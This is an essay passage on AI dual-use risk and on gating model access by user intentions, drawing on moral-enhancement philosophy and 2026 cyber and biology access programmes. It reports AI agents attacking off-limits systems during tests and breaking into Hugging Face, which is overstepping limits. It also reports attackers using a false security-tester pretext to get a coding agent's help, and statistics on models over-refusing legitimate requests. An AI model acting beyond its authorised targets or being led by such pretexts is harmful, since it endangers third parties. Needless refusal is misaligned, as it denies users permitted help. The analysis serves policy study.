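Skill may still matter when the targets are harder. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest that Hack The Box held for 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Teams with AI produced about 1.4 times as much overall, and the best teams up to 4.1 times as much, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams seem to have chosen whether to use AI, so those that did may have been better organised to begin with. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, so it has an interest in finding that skill still matters.

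### Criminals, spies and defenders

Real criminals have been slower to benefit from AI than the results with volunteers might suggest. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a study of 100 million posts from underground forums, which found that most cybercriminals lacked the skill or resources to do anything very new with AI. They used it most successfully to hide patterns that defenders look for and to run social media accounts for harassment and fraud. Forum posts are an imperfect guide because the most capable criminals may not discuss their methods there. An agent that does the whole job also requires less of its user than the tools discussed in the posts.

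In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. That November it reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers had told the AI that they worked for a security company and were testing its clients' defences. The AI made mistakes that slowed them down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

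These cases show that AI has helped people commit serious crimes, but not how often it does. A company can report only the misuse it notices on its own service, and it may prefer to publicise the attacks it stopped.

Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws in their own software, so who benefits depends largely on who finds them first. In August 2025 the American military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched widely used programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the programs.

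Nobody has measured the gains to attackers and defenders in the same experiment. Sperisen and colleagues say that AI may be helping defenders too, which tests like theirs don't measure. They want future tests to include defenders who detect an attack and respond to it. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on how skilled the defenders were.

### Comparing attackers with defenders

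Attackers can adopt a new model faster than most institutions can, as the earlier example of the hospital's security tool showed, but the Edinburgh study suggests that only a minority of attackers do. Even one criminal in a thousand keeping up with the latest agents is enough to put hospitals in danger. A hospital that keeps up, however, makes other hospitals no safer unless it shares what it learns.

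Defenders also have far more to protect. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may not be able to afford the best AI for all their systems, while an attacker can afford to use it on the part he chooses. Suppose a hospital has 200 machines and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, there is about an 87% chance that at least one machine has such a flaw. If AI helps the hospital find and repair half of those flaws, the chance falls only to about 63%. The hospital would have to cut each machine's chance to about 0.1% to bring the overall chance below 20%.

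Software and biology differ most in how long repairs take. An AI system may write a fix for a program within an hour, and the program's maker can send it to millions of customers at almost no cost. Installing the fix takes longer, since a hospital may have to test it and wait for a quiet night to switch off its scanners. Meanwhile, an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong with the program.

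A new virus has no such quick remedy, because most of the work on a vaccine comes after it is designed. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a plan to speed up medical countermeasures, build earlier warning systems, improve diagnostics and give qualified defenders access to the company's models. These priorities are sensible, but the plan doesn't show that defenders are gaining as much as attackers.

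It also matters whether an attacker needs to succeed only once. Someone attacking a hospital's software often needs only one way in, although he may then have to get past several more defences unnoticed. If he does, the hospital can usually restore its records from backups and protect itself against the same method. Patients may die in the meantime, but the attack can spread only to other hospitals with the same flaw.

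In biology, the attacker has to get a long series of steps right before he can release anything. Suppose there are five independent steps and he has a 50% chance of completing each one. His chance of completing them all is about 3%. If AI raises his chance at each step to 80%, his overall chance rises to about 33%, so a fairly modest gain at each step can make him more than ten times as likely to succeed. Defenders benefit from the same arithmetic, because they can stop the whole project by blocking a single step, for instance by preventing him from buying what he needs. Once he has released a virus that spreads, however, they can no longer stop him this way and may have to protect millions of people.

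Persson and Savulescu's claim that harming is easier than benefiting does not fully fit either field. Breaking into one neglected computer is easier than securing all of them, as they would expect. But a good fix to a widely used program can protect millions of people for as long as they use it, much as Harris said of vaccines. Software may therefore become safer in the long run if defenders find most of the serious flaws first, though the period before then could be very bad.

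In biology, large-scale harm still seems hard for a novice to cause, since about 19 in 20 of the volunteers could not complete even a simplified series of tasks in a good laboratory. It is more plausible for someone who already has the skill. A trained person who released a dangerous virus could cause damage within a few weeks that would take many thousands of people months or years to contain.

### Ability and intention

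Everyone in these trials was a volunteer. Gupta and colleagues gave their volunteers a page about an invented attacker's life and motives to help them think like him. People in the laboratory trial were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, but 25 of the 153 still dropped out or missed too many sessions. A real attacker might be far more determined, but he might also be frightened of arrest, unable to concentrate or too impatient to spend eight weeks learning to grow cells.

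The trials therefore measure ability, and provide almost no evidence about how many people would use it to do harm. Suppose AI doubles the share of novices who could carry out an attack, from 1% to 2%. If a thousand novices seriously want to attack, the number who could do so rises from 10 to 20. If only ten want to, the average number rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Trial results would show the same doubling in both cases, but a government would want to respond quite differently to each. In the earlier formula, the trials help to estimate *N*, the number of capable people, but leave *p*, each one's chance of acting, as uncertain as before.

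Forecasters seem to take this into account. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked people what they would conclude if a later laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This would make sense if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and the risk from other sources stayed the same. Those sources could include laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people.

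However, people's intentions may depend partly on their abilities. In the RAND trial of computer attacks, AI helped novices most with the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. A man with a vague wish to hurt his former employer might give up after an evening of confusing manuals, but he may still be trying a week later if an AI model helps him understand them.

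## Whether access should depend on a user's intentions

An AI company can't see its users' intentions. If it knew which users meant harm, it could refuse those few and help everyone else freely. Since it doesn't, anyone who wants access to depend on intentions has to choose what to check instead and decide how many mistakes to accept.

### Gordon and Ragonese's two stages

Gordon and Ragonese wanted to take the danger of enhanced attackers seriously without delaying medical progress or moral enhancement. Their plan would give cognitive enhancement first to scientists working on moral enhancement, and then to anyone who accepted the treatment those scientists developed. The scientists might be studying drugs, brain-computer interfaces or a Socratic AI adviser. They could publish their results and methods in full, because the plan restricts only access to cognitive enhancement.

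The second stage would begin only if these scientists found a safe and effective moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese would encourage everyone to take it but not force anyone, because they think compulsory treatment violates people's authority over their own bodies. They see a side benefit in making moral enhancement a condition of cognitive enhancement, because people with no interest in becoming kinder might take it so they can become cleverer.

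The same incentive makes the treatment less voluntary than it sounds. If most accountants at a firm had enhanced their minds, one who refused moral enhancement might soon lose her job.

Gordon and Ragonese consider the objection that one of the first scientists might be evil, since the plan makes them smarter without first improving their morals. They reply that a small, carefully chosen group is far less likely than the general public to include someone who wants to destroy humanity. Some of the scientists will have ordinary faults, but a researcher who uses his greater intelligence for financial corruption doesn't threaten the species. Gordon and Ragonese would also use psychological profiling to look for the few who might, and would let psychologists decide what to measure.

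Limiting access to a small group reduces risk largely because the group is small. Suppose one person in 10,000 has catastrophic aims. Even without profiling, a random group of 500 people would have only about a 5% chance of including such a person. An AI service with a million users would have about 100 of them. But people don't become scientists at random. If only moral enhancement researchers had a powerful new ability, a patient attacker would have a good reason to become one.

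Another objection is that the enhancement might leak to the public through an accident or human error. Gordon and Ragonese accept this risk because they think failing to develop moral enhancement is more dangerous. Their answer depends on the research succeeding, since otherwise the world would have run the risk for nothing. A leak would also be worse with AI than with a drug, because someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as he likes.

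The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache warned that a cognitively enhanced elite could gain great power over everyone else. Gordon and Ragonese reply that their first stage is less open to this worry because it enhances only a minority. This seems backwards, since a minority with abilities nobody else has is an elite. They are more convincing when they argue that some extra inequality may be better than a growing risk of extinction, though people could use that argument to excuse almost any inequality.

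### What a gate can test

Suppose three people apply to use an AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The first is a hospital's computer engineer, who is honest now but will want revenge when the hospital fires him next year. The second is a security consultant with excellent references who plans to rob his clients. The third is a retired teacher with no computing qualifications who finds flaws in free software as a hobby and reports them to its makers.

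| What the gate tests | Engineer who later changes | Dishonest consultant | Retired teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Gets in | Gets in if he can fake the answers | Gets in |
| Present intention | Gets in, unless someone tests him again later | Fails, if such a test exists | Gets in |
| Stated purpose | Gets in | Gets in by lying | Gets in |
| Identity | Gets in, but leaves a trail | Gets in, but leaves a trail | Gets in |
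| Affiliation | Gets in until he loses his job | Gets in | Fails |
| Past conduct | Gets in until he does something suspicious | Gets in if nobody has caught him before | Gets in, unless she needs a professional record |

The company really wants to know what applicants intend now, but even a perfect test of that would admit the engineer, who means no harm when he applies. A test of character checks for more lasting traits, such as cruelty. It could still miss a kind man who would kill for a cause, and the consultant has every reason to answer as a better person would.

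Asking people what they want the model for is the easiest substitute, but it can work badly. In an example from *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), three leading models refused one request and complied with another that asked for exactly the same actions, because the two had different introductions. Linder and colleagues recommend judging the technical content of a request instead. That helps a company decide which requests are dangerous enough to need a check, but it can't distinguish the consultant from the teacher if both type the same thing.

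Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, combines the two kinds of check. In his example, a vaccine designer and someone who wants to build a virus that escapes the immune system might both ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Under his proposal, anyone could ask the model about basic biology, but users would have to prove their identity before it explained certain gene-editing methods, and would need a biosafety certificate to ask about surface proteins. Without these credentials, the model would refuse to answer, so an attacker couldn't get round it by splitting a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones.

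Wybitul relies on documents because they are harder to fake than a story typed into a chat. An identity check costs less than $2 per person. It discourages people who are afraid of getting caught and helps investigators find them afterwards, though it doesn't reveal what anyone wants. It might deter the consultant, who hopes to enjoy his money, but it would do little to stop an attacker who expected to die.

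A biosafety certificate shows only that a person can handle dangerous material responsibly, not what they intend to do with it. Harris complained that moral enhancement would not stop the village idiot, and a test of motives alone would likewise give access to well-meaning but incompetent people. Requiring a certificate may keep some of them from getting access.

Checking affiliation is the test that deals best with the engineer, provided that the hospital tells the AI company when he leaves, but it treats the teacher worst. A check on past conduct can be fairer to her if the company lets people build up a record of using the model responsibly. The company can also keep checking after it grants access, so it may notice when the engineer starts asking about his old employer's network. However, Wybitul warns that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A woman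 who asks about a virus she has might not want her name attached to the question.

Wybitul distinguishes between adding a gate where a model now refuses everyone and adding one where it now answers everyone. In the first case, honest users can only gain, because they can prove who they are or accept the refusal they would have had anyway. The public is no less safe as long as the checks keep out nearly all the liars. In the second case, the gate takes away the unchecked access that people like the teacher now have.

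Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring checks for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he notes that an existing safety filter wrongly refuses about 0.5%. Most users would never notice the rule, but a virologist might face checks all day, and one in a country that doesn't issue the right certificate might never pass them. Wybitul suggests that companies approve such people individually until there is a better system.

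### A million applicants

Even an accurate test can reject mostly innocent people when very few applicants are dangerous. Suppose a million people apply for access and 100 of them have bad aims. A test that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else would reject 90 dangerous people and 49,995 innocent ones, and would admit ten dangerous people. Fewer than one in 500 of the people it rejected would be dangerous.

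Whether the gate is worth having depends on what people would have done with access. If each dangerous person would have used the model to steal $10,000, the gate prevents $900,000 of theft. That is about $18 for each of the 49,995 innocent people it rejects, and most of them would lose far more than that by going without a good AI model. If each dangerous person would instead have had a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people, the gate saves 90,000 lives on average. The gate would then be a mistake only if the innocent people it rejected would have used the model to save an average of nearly two lives each.

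A gate is more useful against many people who might cause a catastrophe than against a few who almost certainly will. Suppose it cuts the number of dangerous people with access from 100 to ten. If each has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk falls from about 9.5% to 1%, by the earlier formula. But if each has an even chance, the ten who get in are enough to make a catastrophe almost certain.

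The company can make fewer mistakes without finding a better test. It might let everyone who fails take a second, independent test of the same accuracy. Or it might test only people who want help with something dangerous. The table assumes that 10,000 of the million applicants want such help, including all 100 with bad aims.

| Who takes the test | Innocent people rejected | Dangerous people rejected | Dangerous people admitted |
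|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49,995 | 90 | 10 |
| Everyone, with a second chance for those who fail | about 2,500 | 81 | 19 |
| Only the 10,000 who want dangerous help | 495 | 90 | 10 |

A second chance to pass the test spares about 47,500 innocent people from being refused but lets in nine more dangerous ones. That is probably worth it if the danger is fraud, but not if it is an epidemic. Testing only people who want dangerous help spares even more innocent people without letting in any more dangerous ones. This is the best argument for letting people use AI for their tax returns without asking about their morals.

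These figures overstate how much harm the gate prevents. They count all 90 rejected people as harmless from then on, but if half of them got the same help from a rival company, the gate would prevent only half as much harm. The ten who get in are also unlikely to be typical. The consultant prepared for the test and has real references, so the gate may keep out clumsy attackers and admit the most capable ones.

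### Harris on the freedom to do wrong

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this as a warning about moral enhancement. He argues that people who can't choose to do wrong aren't choosing to do right either, and deserve no credit for it. He says he wouldn't wish to give up freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage to make that choice.

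Most victims would presumably not want to die to preserve someone else's freedom to kill them, and being killed takes away all of a person's own freedom. But Harris objects only to measures that make harmful acts *impossible*. He does not object to treating such acts as wrong, or to giving people moral, legal and prudential reasons not to commit them.

Restricting access to an AI doesn't usually take away a person's freedom to choose badly. If an AI company turns the consultant away, he can still decide to rob his clients and try to do it without the model. The objection would have more force against Gordon and Ragonese's second stage if moral enhancement left people unable to choose badly. If it only gave them better motives, they would still have that freedom.

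### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu imagined a much more drastic case, the God Machine, to find out what, if anything, is wrong with taking this freedom away. The machine is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind within nanoseconds without their noticing. It doesn't prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu agree that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only if it prevents a greater evil.

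Persson and Savulescu argue that someone who decides to do the right thing for her own reasons deserves just as much praise when the machine is there as when it isn't, since it did nothing to her. Harris compares her to a man who isn't free to leave a room because the door is locked, though he doesn't know it. Persson and Savulescu reply that if the man stays because he wants to, he still stays freely. The machine also lets people commit plenty of lesser wrongs, which they can learn from. In an earlier paper, quoted by Specker and colleagues, Persson and Savulescu point out that the law already forbids serious crimes, and argue that the absence of victims would outweigh any further loss of freedom.

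Harris responds with the example of a cancelled passport. If the authorities cancel yours without telling you, he thinks you have lost something even if you never try to travel, because you were proud of the freedom it gave you and that freedom was an illusion. He also imagines a seriously ill man who keeps enough painkillers to end his life if he needs to. The machine replaces them with sugar pills, and the man dies naturally without finding out. Harris thinks the machine has wronged him too.

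Both sides may be right, because they are answering different questions. The man in the locked room can stay freely and also lack the freedom to leave. Harris's examples show that losing an option can matter to someone who never uses it. But he chose options worth having, and it is much harder to say what a decent person loses when she can no longer torture a child.

Harris's worry about where the machine would stop is more serious. He thinks it would have to reason for itself, and he imagines it deciding that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, then making all future children blind and incapable of that pleasure. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine regularly and decide borderline cases. But the ban on killing and torturing innocent people would be permanent, and if members of the assembly were about to lift it, the machine would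 change their minds too. That protects people from a bad assembly but offers little protection from a faulty machine, because people can't rely on the assembly's reviews if the machine can change its members' minds.

Harris also accuses Persson and Savulescu of changing their position. In 2008 they wanted moral enhancement strong enough to *ensure* that no one would misuse weapons of mass destruction, and said there were strong reasons to make it compulsory if it was safe. By 2016 they wrote about improving people's motivation, which guarantees nothing, and agreed that the God Machine isn't moral enhancement. The change makes their proposal more reasonable, but only the imaginary machine offers the certainty they originally asked for. Similarly, an access check that lets in ten dangerous people out of 100 can reduce the danger without removing it.

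### Domination and moral ranking

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks Persson and Savulescu misidentify how the God Machine reduces freedom. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, he borrows an example from Philip Pettit, who holds that freedom means not living under someone else's power. A slave's kind master could interfere with every part of his life but never does, yet most people would say the slave isn't free. Sparrow argues that people under the God Machine aren't free either, even if it never interferes with them, because a machine that can stop a murder by changing someone's mind could change it about anything else.

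This objection fits an AI company better than Harris's does. The retired teacher may use a model for years without being refused, but if the company can close her account at any time without explanation, she depends on its goodwill. Her dependence is fairly mild if she can switch to another company and severe if she can't. A gate creates an awkward conflict here, because if the teacher can switch to a rival company, so can the consultant.

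Sparrow also contrasts education with biomedical manipulation. A teacher must be able to give reasons that the pupil could accept or dispute, and the pupil might change the teacher's mind. A drug given to someone else affects that person whether or not there is any good reason for it. By this standard, a company that explained each rejection and allowed an appeal would treat applicants with more respect than one that only sent them a score.

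In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), Sparrow worries about what would happen if scientists could identify some people as morally better than others. Plato thought that a specially qualified class should rule, and Sparrow finds it hard to dismiss similar arguments for giving the morally enhanced more political power. The morally enhanced might also prefer to work with each other, since people who can trust their partners spend less on contracts and checks. Everyone else would then lose opportunities. In *The Possible Effects of Moral Bioenhancement on Political Privileges*, Ram-Tiktin argues that there is reason to reject Sparrow's conclusion that moral bioenhancement might justify political privileges.

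Sparrow is more worried about a false science of moral enhancement than a true one. People disagree so much about morality that a claim to be morally superior is hard to disprove. Authoritarian rulers already say that only they can be trusted with power, and apparent scientific proof of their moral superiority would be very useful to them.

Restrictions on access to AI don't have to rank people in this way. Someone who fails an identity check or lacks a biosafety certificate needn't feel she has been called a bad person. A character test is different, because 49,995 innocent people in the earlier example would have a record of failing it, and employers or landlords might start asking for the result. Sparrow notes that many places stop convicted felons from voting, perhaps partly because they have shown themselves to be untrustworthy. Whether or not that rule is justified, it is at least based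 on something they did.

### A refusal compared with the God Machine

An AI model that refuses to help with an attack interferes with the user much less than the God Machine does. It withholds its help but leaves his mind alone. He knows it has refused, so he can complain, rephrase the request, or look for the answer in a library. Someone who won't lend his car to a bank robber hasn't taken away the robber's freedom, and the same seems true of a company that won't let its model help with an attack.

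Refusing access also leaves the user's motives unchanged. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that an intervention that restricts only what people can do may leave them with immoral motives, in which case it isn't moral enhancement on Douglas's definition. An attacker who is refused may try again the next day with a more convincing story.

But in one respect, refusals interfere more than the God Machine would. Persson and Savulescu's machine stops only atrocious acts, and it can read people's thoughts. An AI model has to infer their intentions from what they type, and it may refuse requests that aren't atrocious. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In cases that involved no dangerous knowledge, the models helped only 40.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped most often,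 in 64.3% of cases. Some of these people may have had excellent reasons for breaking the rule, but a model that treats every rule as binding helps them no more than it would help a cheat.

The two also differ in who controls them. Persson and Savulescu could imagine an elected assembly reviewing the God Machine, but AI companies write the rules for their own models. Anthropic has published a constitution for its general-access Claude models, and says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar framework and says control of AI should not be concentrated in a few hands. OpenAI also recognises that if its models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

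A company can avoid some of that by refusing help only with a short list of very harmful acts, as the God Machine would. But it still has to write the list and decide who is exempt. If a court or an independent panel could overturn those decisions, the teacher would no longer depend entirely on the company's goodwill. The consultant could also appeal, and his references might well win him the case.

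## How AI companies and governments decide who gets access

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began giving vetted users help, mostly with computer security, that the public versions of their models refuse to provide. For a few weeks, the US government also decided which customers could use certain new models.

### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, partly because its safeguards were hindering honest security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find security flaws in his code. He may want to fix them or use them to break in. The request doesn't show which, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking. People who verified their identity met fewer refusals, and research teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI still prohibited both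 groups from stealing data, creating malicious software or testing systems without permission.

In April OpenAI added more tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wanted clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, because it didn't think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". One of its researchers told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. But OpenAI first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of security companies, organisations and researchers, which still required someone to select them.

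An individual applicant shows a government ID, which the company Persona processes. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as whether the applicant's device seems secure. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members have needed a physical security key to log in since September 2026, and those without one go back to standard access. The key helps stop attackers who can't pass the ID check from stealing the account of someone who has.

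The scheme now belongs to a larger programme called Daybreak, which has had two levels since August. As Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, while Daybreak Red also covers simulated attacks. OpenAI considers identity, trust, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely when it decides on a request. That last factor has little to do with trustworthiness, so two equally honest people could get different answers because one of them maintains software that millions of people use.

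OpenAI has good reason to be careful with Daybreak Red. Its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November 2026 to a small group of Red customers. Researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. A dishonest customer who used the model this way could do a great deal of damage before anyone fixed the flaws.

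An honest customer's agent can also do harm. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. Checking users' character would not have prevented this. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes how OpenAI tested whether its new model attacks only the targets a researcher has authorised. OpenAI gave the model a difficult task in an environment where other systems were easy to attack but off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits system in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. It never did so in these tests when given the instructions.

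This is a large improvement, but a small rate can still matter to a customer who runs the agent often. If real work were as tempting as the test, a company running the agent 1,000 times a day without the instructions would have about five such attacks a week.

### Anthropic's partners and tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It started with a much smaller group under *Project Glasswing* (2026), giving access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use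 of the model.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

If a company can admit only a few defenders, choosing those who protect the most makes sense because each approved user then does the most good. But it leaves out a small hospital whose failure would affect only one town. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. The roughly 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of these. Anthropic also expected many rivals to have similar models within six to 12 months, and warned that these rivals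 might release them without safeguards.

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers.

| Tier | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
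| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

To get access to the Defense tier, an individual must have a paid account, provide a photo ID and describe their work, and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registration details and confirm that it has certain security controls. On a Team plan, approval covers everyone on the account, so some people get access without Anthropic checking their identity.

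The Red Team tier requires much more. The organisation must confirm that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its testers use. A security firm can show a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can supply a client reference or an edited report of past work. Firms need separate approval to use Claude on behalf of clients.

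Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier together with the US government. The members of Project Glasswing are moving into this tier.

At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last rule stops only attackers who admit their purpose, so to catch the others Anthropic normally keeps records of how members use its models, although some organisations are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. Approval for security work does not loosen the safeguards on biology, so it does not help a member make a biological virus.

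Vetted users sometimes get the same underlying model as the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's newest restricted model, Mythos, shares its underlying model with the public Claude Fable 5.2 but has different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%, so most scientists lose little by using the public version.

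The public loses much more access in computer security. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. Google has a similar program, the Fairwind Program, that lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that the company first offered only to qualified businesses in the United States. In September 2026, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. To qualify, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and staff to prevent misuse, and limit access to approved people in a secure environment. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* mentions a separate plan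 through which laboratories at American universities can apply.

Organisations that don't need the specialised model can apply for broader biology help from OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove who they are, where they work and that they are authorised to apply. Their research must also fit their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching.

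OpenAI also requires the institution to make someone responsible for noticing insider threats and to report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

The vaccine researcher should qualify if she works at a recognised institute, since her question about the virus that will not grow fits its mission. An attacker working alone would not qualify. An attacker at the same institute could state the same purpose, and OpenAI would depend on his colleagues to notice something wrong. This reliance on colleagues may be the most sensible part of the scheme, because it restores some of the scrutiny that a person can avoid by learning biology from AI.

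The drawback is that a good scientist without a suitable institution can't get access. A small laboratory in a poor country may do valuable work on local diseases but have nobody to put in charge of preventing insider threats.

### What the checks can detect

None of these schemes asks applicants about their values. The companies check facts that other people can confirm, and then monitor what users do.

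| Scheme | Identity | Employer | Stated purpose | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individual security researchers | Government ID | Not needed for an individual application | Intended use | Automated monitoring |
| Anthropic, Defense tier | Photo ID or business registration | Not needed for an individual application | Description of security work | Records of use |
| Anthropic, Red Team tier | Business registration and applicant's ID | Required | Description of security work | Past work, background checks, records of use |
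| OpenAI, biology research | Verified identity | Required | Must fit the institution's mission | Institution reports misuse |

The background check in the Red Team tier comes closest to a test of character. It might reveal a conviction for fraud, but Anthropic relies on the employer to run the check.

The retired teacher who finds flaws as a hobby can apply to Anthropic's Defense tier as an individual, and her lack of qualifications won't necessarily count against her. But she can't enter the Red Team tier, however many flaws she has reported, because only organisations can apply to it.

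If the hospital engineer applied as an individual, his approval isn't tied to his job, so he might keep it after the hospital fires him. Anthropic would then have to notice from his requests that something had changed.

The dishonest consultant may get access most easily. He has a registered firm, a recent credit for reporting a flaw, and clients who will vouch for him, and everything on his form is true. The evidence Anthropic collected would mainly help the police find him after he had misused his access.

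The companies seem to understand these limits. In April OpenAI said that access to riskier abilities would require stronger verification, clearer signals of intent and better visibility into use. It warned that it might restrict access for customers whose settings kept it from seeing their requests. Under this approach, the company keeps checking customers after it approves them, which suits cases like the engineer's.

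### The US government's part

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary. That month the government also ordered that foreign nationals be barred from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both models off.

Nationality is a crude test for deciding who gets access. A US rule that admitted only citizens would keep out a Canadian hospital's security team but let in an American criminal. Such a rule may make more sense if the main fear is foreign governments, though they can recruit US citizens.

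On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. Releasing Mythos first made sense because it was going to a few organisations the government had approved, whereas Fable was meant for the public.

The same day, OpenAI said it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the administration. OpenAI did not name the initial customers, who numbered about 20. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but did not want such a process to "become the long-term default".

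Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in his industry thought the action that led to Fable's shutdown had any factual basis. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic was partly responsible. He said its chief executive had told officials in April that Mythos was in effect a cyber weapon, and there was some truth in the warning.

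Sacks has a point, since a company that describes its product as dangerous should expect officials to take an interest. But Trahan's complaint is about how officials chose the customers, and it applies even if the danger is real. A firm left off the list couldn't judge whether the government had excluded it for a good reason, for a political reason or by mistake. It also had less chance of getting access from another company. If one company rejects the retired teacher, she can apply to another, but a government can block access to several companies' newest models at once.

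The White House's "trusted partner" programme lets companies use the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that membership was highly sought after in corporate America, and that there was similar confusion about the programme outside the administration. Early access helps defenders find flaws before attackers have the same model. It could also help an ordinary business get ahead of its competitors, so companies have a reason to want a place even if they have little to defend.

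The strictest limits did not last long. GPT-5.6 Sol became more widely available in July, and the public could use Fable 5.1 by October. The American government still helps decide who enters Anthropic's Specialized tier. This is easier to defend than choosing the customers for a whole model, because only a few organisations are involved, and they want to test power grids, aircraft systems and bank transfers. Governments may know things about these applicants that an AI company does not. The arrangement is still awkward for a foreign power company, which has to satisfy American officials before it can use the tier to test its own grid.

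### What the companies have published

To judge whether an access scheme works, outsiders would want to know at least how many people it admits, how many honest people it turns away or blocks, and how many members misuse their access.

Anthropic has been fairly open about how many partners it has admitted to Glasswing, reporting about 50 at first and then about 150 more. In April, OpenAI said it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The rules of the Cyber Verification Program limit how many users each organisation can have but don't include the number of members.

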